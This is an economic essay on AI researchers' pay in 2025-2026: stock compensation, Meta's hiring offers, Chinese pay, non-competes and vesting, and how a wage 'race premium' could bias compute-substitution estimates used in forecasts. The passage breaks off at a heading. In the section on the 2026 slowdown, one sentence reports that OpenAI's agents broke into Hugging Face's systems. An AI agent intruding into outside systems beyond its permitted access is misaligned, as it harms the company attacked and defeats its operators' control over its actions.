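Stock pay cost Anthropic $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the public document that a company files before selling shares. Part of the increase reflects hiring. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees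 Into Centi-Millionaires*.

The $2.2 billion also leaves out Anthropic's restricted stock units, shares that staff earn over several years, because the company could not record their cost before it went public. Anthropic expects to record $23.7 billion for these units in the following years, or about $4.5 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Like OpenAI's average, this figure does not separate researchers from other staff.

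Stock can also raise employees' pay without any decision by the employer or any change in their work. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged for staff and other shareholders to sell shares at $25.91 each. By November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78. Over those seven months, 100,000 shares would have risen in value from $2.6 million to at least $7 million.

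Large share sales by staff are misleading for the same reason. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, according to 宁明亮Seerning, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Much of that money probably came from growth in the value of shares they had received years earlier.

### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

Meta began its hiring campaign in June 2025 by investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Kopytoff reports that Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

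Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Zuckerberg called many of the reported numbers inaccurate but acknowledged a premium for the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay, according to 宁明亮Seerning. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real.

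These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A $100 million signing bonus would be paid at the start, but a $100 million package spread over four years comes to $25 million a year, and a recruit who leaves early may lose much of it. Altman had a reason to make Meta's offers sound extravagant. Meta's existing staff might have asked for the same pay, so the company had a reason to play the offers down.

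Two larger figures come from press reports. Bloomberg reported a contract worth $200 million over several years for an engineer who had led Apple's AI models team. The $250 million that Sanders and Schneier cite was Meta's reported offer to the AI researcher Matt Deitke, or $62.5 million a year over four years.

Pay had started to rise before Meta's campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the highest base salaries offered to machine learning scientists jumped in 2024, according to American employers' applications for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. Meta's offers seem to have put pressure on its competitors to raise pay. After several researchers left OpenAI, its chief research officer told staff that the company was revising their pay.

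### Estimates from postdoc to star

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that researchers' pay ranged from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a star researcher. For postdocs, it used data from a National Science Foundation report. For typical researchers at frontier labs, it used self-reported pay for mid-level OpenAI researchers from the website Levels.fyi. Its estimate for stars relies on news reports, so it isn't independent evidence of Meta's offers.

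The estimates cover pay at a single point in time, so they don't show how fast it rose. Infobae reports that pay for top-level researchers has risen by 50 percent since 2022 and exceeds $10 million a year in some cases. That rise is modest compared with what headlines suggest. A few exceptional contracts could have raised the highest pay enormously while most senior researchers gained much less.

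### Pay in China

Most evidence on Chinese pay comes from recruiters and unnamed employees. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes several levels of pay in 2026, shown here with approximate dollar values.

| Group | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most sought-after researchers | Over 100 million a year | Over $14 million | A few per company |
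| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million a year | Over $1.4 million | 10 to 20 per large company |
| The best new graduates | 5 million or more a year | $700,000 or more | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary researchers | 2 to 3 million a year | $280,000 to $420,000 | The largest group |
| PhD interns on core projects | Up to 5,000 to 6,000 a day | Up to $700 to $830 a day | Not given |

One researcher at a large company said the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept had doubled in a year, from 1 million yuan to 2 million. Interns' pay seems to have risen even more. An intern on a core project can now earn in two days what PhD interns averaged in a month two years earlier, although this exaggerates the rise because it compares today's best-paid interns with the average intern then.

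Recruiters' figures don't always agree. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that core specialists with three to five years' experience routinely earn 10 million yuan or more at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. That would be surprising if the other report is right that only 10 to 20 people at each large company earn that much. Pay may have risen between the two reports, or the recruiters may have been describing different groups. Recruiters also have an interest in making pay sound high if their fees depend on salaries.

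Recruiters and employees say companies are buying knowledge as well as labour. Chinese researchers use "recipe" for the choices behind a successful model, such as its size, its mix of training data and the tricks that made training work. A full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so hiring someone who has already seen the results can be much cheaper than repeating it. One recruiter estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

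ByteDance, for example, reportedly paid more than 10 million yuan a year for Zhou Chang, who had worked on pre-training at Alibaba. According to Wallstreetcn, he soon helped ByteDance make a breakthrough in models that work with images and video. Knowledge gained at a rival can justify high pay even without better AI tools or a winner-take-all race. As this knowledge spreads between companies, it also makes a one-month lead less valuable.

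An unnamed employee of one large company said that it tries to hire all ten of a competitor's most important people. If they refuse, he said, it encourages them to start their own businesses and helps them find investors. The company gets no research from those who start businesses, so the main benefit is a weaker rival. This is close to the motive in the bidding models, but the evidence is one person's account.

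At the end of 2025, ByteDance responded to competition for staff by raising its bonus budget by 35 percent and increasing the maximum pay in every grade. An employee said that it also keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. The extra teams should reduce what ByteDance needs to pay to keep any one person. Some of what it spends to protect itself against poaching therefore goes to extra staff instead of higher wages, and a study of pay would not count it.

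By December 2026, only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford heavy pre-training, according to a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews, but pay for the best specialists had stayed high. Pay in a race can rise when fewer labs compete. In the earlier contest example, the highest bid doubled when the number of evenly matched labs fell from ten to five. In the ordinary auction example, average pay fell by less than 5 percent when the number of bidders fell from 20 to 10.

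High pay at a time when a dozen companies were pre-training models therefore fits either explanation. The number of bidders may not have fallen, because carmakers, drug companies and start-ups were now competing for the same people. Employers had also become choosier, so their hires in late 2026 may have been better than those of a year earlier.

The timing of the rise is stronger evidence of its cause. Chinese pay surged in late 2025 after one large technology company offered core engineers at leading model start-ups triple their salaries, and the start-ups raised pay to about 10 million yuan to keep them. Better AI tools are unlikely to have caused a sudden rise that began with one company's offers. Competition between employers explains it well, but ordinary competition would be enough, without a race to advanced AI.

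### Who received the higher pay

Researchers outside the leading labs also received high offers. According to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026), Israeli companies offered AI researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options in 2026. Generative AI developers earned an average of 46,800 shekels a month in the first half of 2025, but that average covers a wider range of jobs, so comparing the figures doesn't show how much researchers' pay rose. Some of the Israeli employers are building advanced models too.

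The movement of staff is a better test than pay, since labs can push up pay everywhere, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months, so it must have drawn many people from elsewhere. In China, more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the largest internet companies in a year. Some joined competing labs, but others founded start-ups or went into industry, including a Baidu vice president who now leads AI research at a heavy machinery maker. Demand for AI products probably explains those moves better than a race to build the most advanced model.

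Growing sales could also explain much of the pay at Anthropic, where revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Output may have risen too. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more research progress.

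Labs clearly targeted competitors' staff. Of 11 recruits Wang listed in the summer of 2025, seven had worked at OpenAI. In China, an employee of a company recruiting from ByteDance's data teams said people could double their pay by moving. A test of the defence premium would need to compare these recruits with equally able people from companies outside the race, and neither report does this. OpenAI may simply have employed many of the best researchers.

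Knowledge of a rival's recipes seems to explain only part of researchers' pay. The best new Chinese graduates earn more than most experienced researchers, although few of them can have led a large training run at another company. Employers must also be paying for ability, or to stop competitors from hiring them.

### Why Meta bid so much when it was behind

Meta was reportedly behind its competitors when it made its offers. In the simple contest model, a lab that is a year ahead can bid $250 million for a researcher who might otherwise join one of its two followers, while that follower can bid only $201 million. If the model included everything that mattered, OpenAI would have outbid Meta.

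The follower can outbid the leader if the researcher brings useful knowledge. Suppose this knowledge saves the follower a tenth of a month, as in the earlier example of level labs. At a κ of 0.075 and with a $1 trillion prize, the saving is worth $1.3 billion to the follower. It costs the leader only $0.9 billion, because part of the follower's gain comes from the third lab's chance of winning. The follower can now bid $1.5 billion and the leader $1.2 billion. Saving the follower only ten hours would be enough to make it the higher bidder.

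This explanation works only if the follower has a real chance of winning. At a κ of 0.75, a follower a year behind would gain $9 million from saving a tenth of a month. If Meta's offers were rational bids in such a race, Meta must have thought that the contest was less decisive, that it was less than a year behind, or that its recruits would save it much more than a tenth of a month.

Meta's wealth provides a simpler explanation for such pay. The company earned a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024, so a researcher who raised one year's profit by 0.16 percent would cover a $100 million package. Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto's business school, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that someone who raised profit by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. He also doubted that AI was clearly a winner-take-all market, as a sports championship is.

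Spare cash lets a company bid up to what it thinks a researcher is worth, though it doesn't make the researcher more valuable. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, so it depended on investors and stock to compete with Meta. Anthropic later had far more room to bid, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments by June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

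Meta may also have had to pay more for the same person because its lab was behind. A researcher leaving OpenAI could lose stock in a company whose value was rising quickly, as well as the chance to work at a leading lab. Globes reports that AI researchers often choose an employer for its research problems, colleagues and computing resources.

Finally, Meta may have overbid. A company knows less about a competitor's researcher than the current employer does, and the bidder that most overestimates a researcher's ability is the most likely to hire them. Meta's hiring campaign was the most expensive in the industry, but it doesn't seem to have enlarged the company's research team. People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn data, counted 778 research scientists who joined Meta in the year to August 2026 and 785 who left, according to 宁明亮Seerning. However, LinkedIn profiles are an incomplete record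 of staff, and the new recruits may have been better than the people they replaced.

### Pay after the slowdown events of 2026

Several events between July and September 2026 could have changed what labs believed about the race. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later announced pauses in some of its training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September, and the White House accord followed at the end of that month. If labs then expected a lasting slowdown, they would probably have offered frontier researchers less, while pay for work on existing products stayed about the same.

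Short pauses would be hard to detect in pay. Suppose one of three tied labs stops training and falls half a month behind. If κ is 0.075, the value of another month to that lab falls by only 1.3 percent. If κ is 0.75, the value falls by 14 percent for that lab and rises by 5 percent for each of the other two. If all three labs paused for the same time, the value of a month would not change.

It would matter much more if labs expected a binding limit on speed, but there is little sign that they did. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. The company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Such contracts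 are hard to cancel, though, so they may reflect what Anthropic expected before the events of the summer.

The company accounts end too early to test whether pay changed after the accord. OpenAI's British accounts end in December 2025, and the Anthropic stock costs reported by NDTV Profit end in June 2026. Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 is for 30 September, the day after the accord. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the right months, but it gives total costs, which include chips as well as staff. Reports of high Chinese pay continue until December, but no Chinese company signed the accord.

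A useful test would compare job offers from before July with offers from after September. Average pay would change too slowly, because most researchers would still be on earlier contracts. The test would also need to compare offers to people working on the next frontier model with offers to people of similar seniority working on existing products at the same lab. Suppose offers to the first group fell from $2 million to $1.7 million, or 15 percent, while offers to the second fell from $1 million to $950,000, or 5 percent. The extra fall of 10 percentage points would be evidence that the race premium had shrunk.

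Making the same comparison at a trading firm that employs AI researchers would help rule out a general change in demand for research skills. Offers to recruits from rival labs should also fall more than offers to equally able recruits from elsewhere. If every lab's offers fell equally for all kinds of work, a shortage of money would be a more likely cause. 宁明亮Seerning argues that pay depends on how much cash large technology companies have. These companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026 and were borrowing more to do it.

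Analysts would also need to know how many shares each offer contained. Before Anthropic's listing, reports suggested that the company might be worth $2 trillion, but the top of the November price range implied about $1.02 trillion. An analyst who valued the same shares at the first figure and then at the second would conclude that pay had roughly halved, even if Anthropic was as determined to win the race as before.

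## Contract terms and the reasons employers give

Total pay reflects every reason a lab has for wanting a researcher. A few contract terms come closer to showing a single reason, because under those terms the lab is paying for something other than research.

### Paid non-competes at Google DeepMind

Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind, whose leadership is in London, was enforcing non-compete clauses of six to 12 months against some of its AI researchers, who stayed on the payroll but could not join a rival. Britain allows such clauses if they are reasonable, whereas California's courts do not uphold them. Edward Hughes spent three months on paid leave before co-founding Inherent, a London start-up. In The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026), he compares such waits to buying a great striker who sits on the bench while the other teams play.

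John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Love, Mascarenhas and Metz, in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic*, report that he would probably not start until 2027 and mention Britain's lengthy non-competes in the same context. Jumper said only that he would take time to recharge, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. A long gap between jobs therefore doesn't prove that an employer paid for it.

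An employer that pays a departing researcher not to work expects to gain at least as much as it pays, since it could usually release the researcher and save the salary. If the researcher earns $2 million a year and sits out six months, the employer spends $1 million and gets no research, so it must think the delay is worth at least $1 million.

That is a very low bar in the earlier contest between three level labs, with a κ of 0.075 and a $1 trillion prize. A month's delay at one lab is worth $8.3 billion to each of the others, so a $1 million payment is worth making if it delays the rival by five minutes. Losing an ordinary researcher for six months would delay the rival by about two hours, worth $25 million. The gain would far exceed the payment, but an outsider could conclude only that it was more than $1 million.

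The payment is more informative if the race is weak. With a κ of 0.01 and a $100 billion prize, the same two hours are worth about $330,000, so the lab would do better to release an ordinary researcher. Paying $1 million would make sense only for someone who does the work of three ordinary researchers or knows something valuable.

### Secrets and the length of the wait

Even without a race, an employer can justify the same payment as a way to protect secrets. Suppose the researcher knows a training method that would let a competitor take $3 million in sales from the employer if the competitor learned it today. Other companies will discover the method within six months anyway. Paying the researcher $1 million to stay away from competitors until then saves the employer $3 million in sales.

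DeepMind tries to delay the spread of its methods. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. If most of its secrets lose their value in six months, secrecy does not easily explain the second half of a 12-month non-compete, and the lab may also want to deny rivals the researcher's labour. But British non-competes also typically last six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). About five million employees have one, so DeepMind may have followed common practice.

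English law also encourages employers to cite secrecy as their reason for non-competes. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains that courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, typically confidential information or customer relationships. A lab that mainly wanted to slow a rival down would still have to defend the clause as protecting such an interest, so its legal arguments would reveal little about its motive.

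Long non-competes are common in finance, where no one expects a single firm to win a final prize. Portfolio managers at leading London hedge funds often have to wait 18 months to two years before joining a competitor. British workers usually receive nothing during a non-compete, so DeepMind's willingness to pay is stronger evidence of a race than the length of its clauses. France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay, so payment there is much weaker evidence.

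Even in Britain, employers may have other reasons to pay people while a contract bars them from joining a rival. Recruits who could work in California without such a restriction may refuse a contract that imposes one without pay. Holding one person to the clause may also discourage colleagues from leaving, so the lab would gain from their continued work as well as from delaying the rival.

Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical workers through public information, found that 60 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Nolan's interviewees blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and low morale. Zeki's researchers think that stricter publication rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive. If so, DeepMind is losing some staff because of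 its secrecy, an effect that pay figures don't show.

### What a wait does to a rival's offer

A non-compete lowers what a rival would pay, especially if the rival expects the race to end soon. Suppose the rival expects it to end in 18 months and values each month of work equally. A researcher who must wait 12 months can contribute for only six, so the rival would bid a third of what it would pay for someone available immediately. A company that expects to need the researcher for ten years would lose only a tenth of the value. Comparing offers to similar researchers in London and California could therefore show how soon employers expect the race to end.

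Anthropic hired Jumper, which suggests that it expected him to be useful in 2027. It therefore probably didn't believe the race would be over within months, though it could still have believed the race would end a year or two later.

A change in British law may provide a better test. In October 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans to restrict non-competes, and his government intends to set out the details in early 2027. If researchers' pay then rises in London relative to California, the difference would suggest how much the clauses had been saving employers. Some rise would be normal in any industry, since stricter enforcement lowered earnings by up to 4 percent in a study cited by the Department for Business and Trade. A much larger rise at AI labs would point to something unusual about them, though the reason could be the small number of employers bidding for researchers.

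Labs might also replace non-competes with longer garden leave. The technology founders who lobbied Burnham asked him to restrict that as well.

### Bonuses, deadlines and vesting

A retention bonus pays a researcher for staying until a certain date. If better tools have made researchers more productive, a lab would have reason to raise the pay of everyone who produces more, for as long as they do. A lab worried about a race would give bonuses to the people its close rivals want, and would probably set the date near when it expects the race to end. OpenAI's 2025 pay revision looks like a response to Meta's hiring, but any employer might respond the same way to better outside offers.

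Terms that penalise people only for joining a competitor would reveal more about an employer's motives. The Department for Business and Trade notes that employers might adopt such terms if Britain banned non-competes. Suppose a researcher would lose $3 million in deferred pay by moving to a rival lab but would keep it by moving to a university. The lab would then be paying the researcher $3 million to stay away from rivals. If it cared only about losing the researcher's output, it would treat both moves alike. But as with garden leave, the purpose could be to protect secrets.

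Job offers that expire within days are less informative, because a lab has reason to make them whether better tools or a race makes the researcher valuable. Suppose a lab would pay a researcher up to $30 million, and the current employer would pay up to $25 million. If the researcher accepts $15 million before the current employer can respond, the lab avoids a bidding war and saves about $10 million. A race does make waiting more expensive, but in the earlier example a week of an ordinary researcher's work is worth only about $2 million.

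Researchers may also want their money quickly. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI does more of the work of developing new models. These researchers would prefer guaranteed pay now to a larger sum in four years, even if their employer expected to need them for longer.

This preference matters for vesting, the schedule on which staff earn their shares. Many technology companies give no shares to people who leave in their first year. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shortened this wait to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December. Suppose a recruit is due $12 million in shares over four years and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of leaving after nine months. If they left then, they would get nothing under a one-year wait but keep $2.25 million if there were no wait. Removing the wait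 is therefore worth about $560,000 to them on average, although the advertised package is the same.

A lab that cared only about keeping its current staff from rivals would want a longer wait. Shortening the wait makes the lab more attractive to recruits but also makes it cheaper for them to leave. The change is therefore good evidence that recruits have bargaining power, but it doesn't show whether that power comes from the race, better tools or rising sales.

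### Licensing a start-up to hire its staff

Some large companies have paid to license a start-up's technology and hired its leading staff at the same time, without buying the whole company. Google did this in 2024 with Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Love and colleagues report that the deal valued the company at $2.5 billion, while Mint puts the reported price at $2.7 billion. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the deal as a payment of more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his team.

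These sums also covered a licence and the hiring of several colleagues, and a start-up's investors normally expect a share of the proceeds, so they can't be read as Shazeer's pay. If Google was mainly trying to keep the team from rivals, the price should have depended on who else might have hired them, and Google could have left the technology unused. If it was paying for more productive researchers, it needed enough work from them to justify the cost.

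Google got some work from Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini model and was developing a new version of the transformer that showed promising results, according to one of Love and colleagues' sources. But he left for OpenAI less than two years after the deal, so any money Google paid to keep him away from rivals brought only a temporary benefit.

Shortly before Shazeer announced his move, Google moved computing power from one of his projects to a team in London. Axios reports that top researchers care a lot about access to computing power, so a lab could try to keep someone by giving their project more chips than its results justify. A study of wages would not measure this part of the defence premium.

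Meta's deal with Scale AI is even harder to interpret as pay. Fortune (2025) describes it as a way to bring in Alexandr Wang, but Meta also acquired a large stake in the business. Only what Meta paid above the stake's value could count as the price of hiring Wang and his colleagues.

Investors' reactions also give a rough idea of what a departure costs an employer. When news broke in June 2026 that two more senior researchers planned to leave Google for Anthropic, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 1.2 percent. That is $12 billion for every $1 trillion of the company's value, far more than any reported pay package. However, the shares recovered most of the loss by the end of the day, and investors may have taken the departures as a sign of problems inside Google.

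### What executives say about their reasons

Because the race premium depends on beliefs, lab leaders' own explanations are evidence. In a September 2025 interview on the podcast *Access*, quoted by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that the risk was "higher on the other side". He said that if superintelligence were possible in three years, a company that had planned for five would be "out of position" on the most important new technology.

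His comparison implies a minimum cost of being late. Let p be the chance that superintelligence is possible in three years. If building early would waste $200 billion when it is not, building early is worthwhile if

p × cost of being late > (1 − p) × $200 billion

Being two years late must cost more than $200 billion, or about $8 billion a month, if p is 50 percent, and more than $800 billion, or about $33 billion a month, if p is 20 percent. The contest model's $16.7 billion for a level lab lies between the two monthly figures, though Zuckerberg gave no probability and was not offering an estimate.

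He was also talking about construction rather than pay. The same fear of delay would justify higher pay, and Meta's chief financial officer said that the company's $600 billion commitment through 2028 would cover new hires as well as data centres, according to Fortune (2025). But his remarks about construction show a strong fear of delay without showing that he thought a lead of a few months would be decisive. A company can lose heavily by being two years late to a large market even if several competitors prosper there.

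Zuckerberg had investors to reassure. Molla reports in *Zuckerberg* that he called it "quite possible" in the same interview that AI was a bubble, so he needed a reason to keep spending. Meta did commit the money, which makes his stated fear more credible. But the spending is weaker evidence that the fear caused it, because a company that expected fast growth in ordinary AI products might have built just as much.

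In his claim about $100 million signing bonuses, Sam Altman described a competitor's offers and did not explain what OpenAI was willing to pay. Benjamin Mann, the Anthropic co-founder who confirmed the offers, said on *Lenny's Podcast* in July 2025 that $100 million over four years was cheap compared with the value one person could create, because even running Anthropic's models slightly more efficiently would be worth a great deal. Like the earlier calculation from Meta's profit, this reason depends on the size of the business and requires neither a race nor better AI tools.

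Dario Amodei has come closest to describing a decisive lead. In a January 2025 essay supporting limits on China's access to chips, he argued that AI systems could eventually help make smarter ones, so a temporary lead for the United States and its allies might become lasting. The same process could help one company pull ahead of another, but a company's lead over American rivals might be harder to keep because those rivals can buy advanced chips.

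A lab that believes in such a lead may still not be the highest bidder. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei was concerned about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than its mission. A lab with this concern might offer less than it thinks a researcher is worth. Researchers who care which company wins may also accept less from the one they favour and demand more from the others. The race would then affect where researchers choose to work as well as what they are paid, and a follower might pay more than the leader for the same person.

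Private records would be better evidence than interviews. In the no-poaching case, executives' emails showed how they tried to stop competitors from hiring their staff. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. Documents from that case could show how much OpenAI valued the candidates' knowledge. To identify a race premium, though, researchers would need more specific evidence, such as a memo in which a lab's leaders put a dollar value on a one-month lead or approved a higher offer because a particular rival would otherwise hire the candidate.

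## Estimates of research production that use researcher pay

Lab memos estimating the value of a month's lead are not public, so economists who study AI research have to use ordinary pay data. Some treat pay as a measure of what a researcher contributes. If part of that pay is a race premium, their estimates of research production will contain an error, and so will any forecasts of how fast AI could speed up its own development that use those estimates.

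### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how readily labs substitute between researchers and computing power. If AI systems take over the thinking in AI research, the supply of thinking could grow enormously while the supply of chips grows slowly. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and each software advance might speed up the next. If it is below 1, progress stalls for lack of experiments, unless each discovery makes later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff could have caused an intelligence explosion.

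The method assumes that labs keep their costs as low as possible, so relative prices reflect what one more researcher or chip adds to research. In that case,

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2 and wages double relative to the price of computing power, a lab will use four times as much computing power per person.

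The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, Whitfill and Wu divided total staff costs in the companies' accounts by estimated headcount. For other years and labs, they estimated salaries from job adverts, visa records, news reports and pay websites, and assumed salary was always 40 percent of total pay. For the price of computing power, they used the rental price of the chips each lab probably used, adjusted for speed.

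They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used to train models, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a very different split. Final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending that year. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The definitions may differ, and assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ as long as the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

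Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using computing power itself, and again using the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models. They used the second measure because a given amount of computing power allows fewer such experiments as models grow.

| Version of the data | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
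| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wage differences predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two main estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power have opposite implications. An elasticity of 2.58 implies that researchers can easily make up for scarce chips. The other estimate, −0.10, effectively means zero because this elasticity cannot be negative, and it implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs used far more computing power per person, which looks like easy substitution. But frontier-size experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and the data do not show labs cutting back on them.

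That last result depends heavily on the one-third assumption, which fixes the number of frontier-size experiments each lab could run in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that their lower estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Once the equation accounts for training compute, research compute adds no information, so the estimate depends on how headcount varied with relative wages.

The higher estimate is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Other researchers have still used them. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu when it suggests that a shortage of computing power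 for experiments could hold back AI progress.

### What a race premium does to the estimate

A larger prize does not by itself distort the estimate of σ. In Gan's contest, a month saved by researchers is worth as much as a month saved by chips, so the prize cancels out of the ratio of wages to compute prices, as in the earlier comparison of bids. If researchers are scarcer than chips, their relative pay will still rise, but the lab will respond by buying more chips per researcher, which is the response the equation measures.

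A defence premium does not cancel, because the lab is also paying to keep the researcher from a rival. If this adds a fraction d to pay, then

wage ÷ price of compute = (1 + d) × research added by one more researcher ÷ research added by one more unit of compute

Suppose that the true elasticity is 1 and that a researcher's contribution doubles relative to that of a unit of compute. A lab that minimises its costs will then have twice as much computing power per person. If a defence premium of 50 percent appears over the same period, relative pay triples. An economist who takes pay as a measure of contribution would calculate

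σ = ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63

and conclude that researchers and chips are much harder to substitute than they are.

In the earlier bidding model, three evenly matched labs pay a premium of 50 percent if competition pushes pay to the limit. With two labs, the premium would be 100 percent and the estimate 0.5. With ten labs, the estimate would be 0.87.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing. The figure of 0.63 falls within that range, so an economist might take the estimate as confirmation.

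The difference between 0.63 and 1 would have a large effect on a forecast. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If computing power and researchers start with equal weight, the same formula gives a limit of about 3.3-fold at 0.63 and no limit at the true value of 1.

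Only a change in the premium causes this error. If every lab had always paid 50 percent above a researcher's contribution, the constant in the equation would absorb the premium. The size of the error also depends on how much relative prices changed for other reasons. If the true ratio rose 20-fold over a long period, introducing the same premium during that period would make the measured ratio rise 30-fold, and the estimate would be 0.88.

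The premium is therefore probably not the main problem with Whitfill and Wu's figures. Their data end in 2024, before Meta's largest reported offers, and the choice of compute prices changes the higher estimate by more than the premium in this example would. The estimate for 2020 onwards is lower than the one for the full period, as we would expect if the defence premium were growing, but it is too imprecise to be strong evidence of that. The premium would be more likely to distort a new study that used data from 2025 and 2026.

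Such a study might avoid the error by accident. If a lab pays the whole premium in stock and the data include only salaries, measured pay doubles in the example instead of tripling, and the estimate is correct. But if a lab moves ordinary pay from salary into stock, a study that assumes salary is always 40 percent of pay would underestimate researchers' pay.

Whitfill and Wu were concerned about a different error, which could arise if researchers become better at using computing power. Their pay and their use of chips may then rise together, which could look like substitution. To reduce this risk, Whitfill and Wu used local pay for skilled workers to predict differences in labs' wages. The same technique would remove the error from a defence premium if the race did not affect local pay, which is doubtful where labs compete with other employers for the same people.

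### When chips are scarce too

Labs may also buy chips partly to keep them from rivals. If this adds 50 percent to chip prices as well, the two premiums cancel and the estimate returns to 1. If it adds only 25 percent, because some of the chips would have gone to companies outside the race, measured relative pay rises by a factor of 2.4 and the estimate is 0.79.

However, a shortage can also make the error worse. Anthropic has always had more customer demand than its available computing power could serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company links a jump in its revenue per dollar of computing power to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, which suggests it can't quickly get more chips when they become more valuable. An extra chip may then be worth more to a lab than its rental price. If it is worth 50 percent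 more, and pay includes a 50 percent defence premium, measured relative pay rises 4.5-fold and the estimate falls to 0.46.

The effect of scarce chips therefore depends on whether buyers have already bid up their price. Public rental prices may not reflect such an increase, since labs get much of their computing power through long-term private contracts.

### Spending shares

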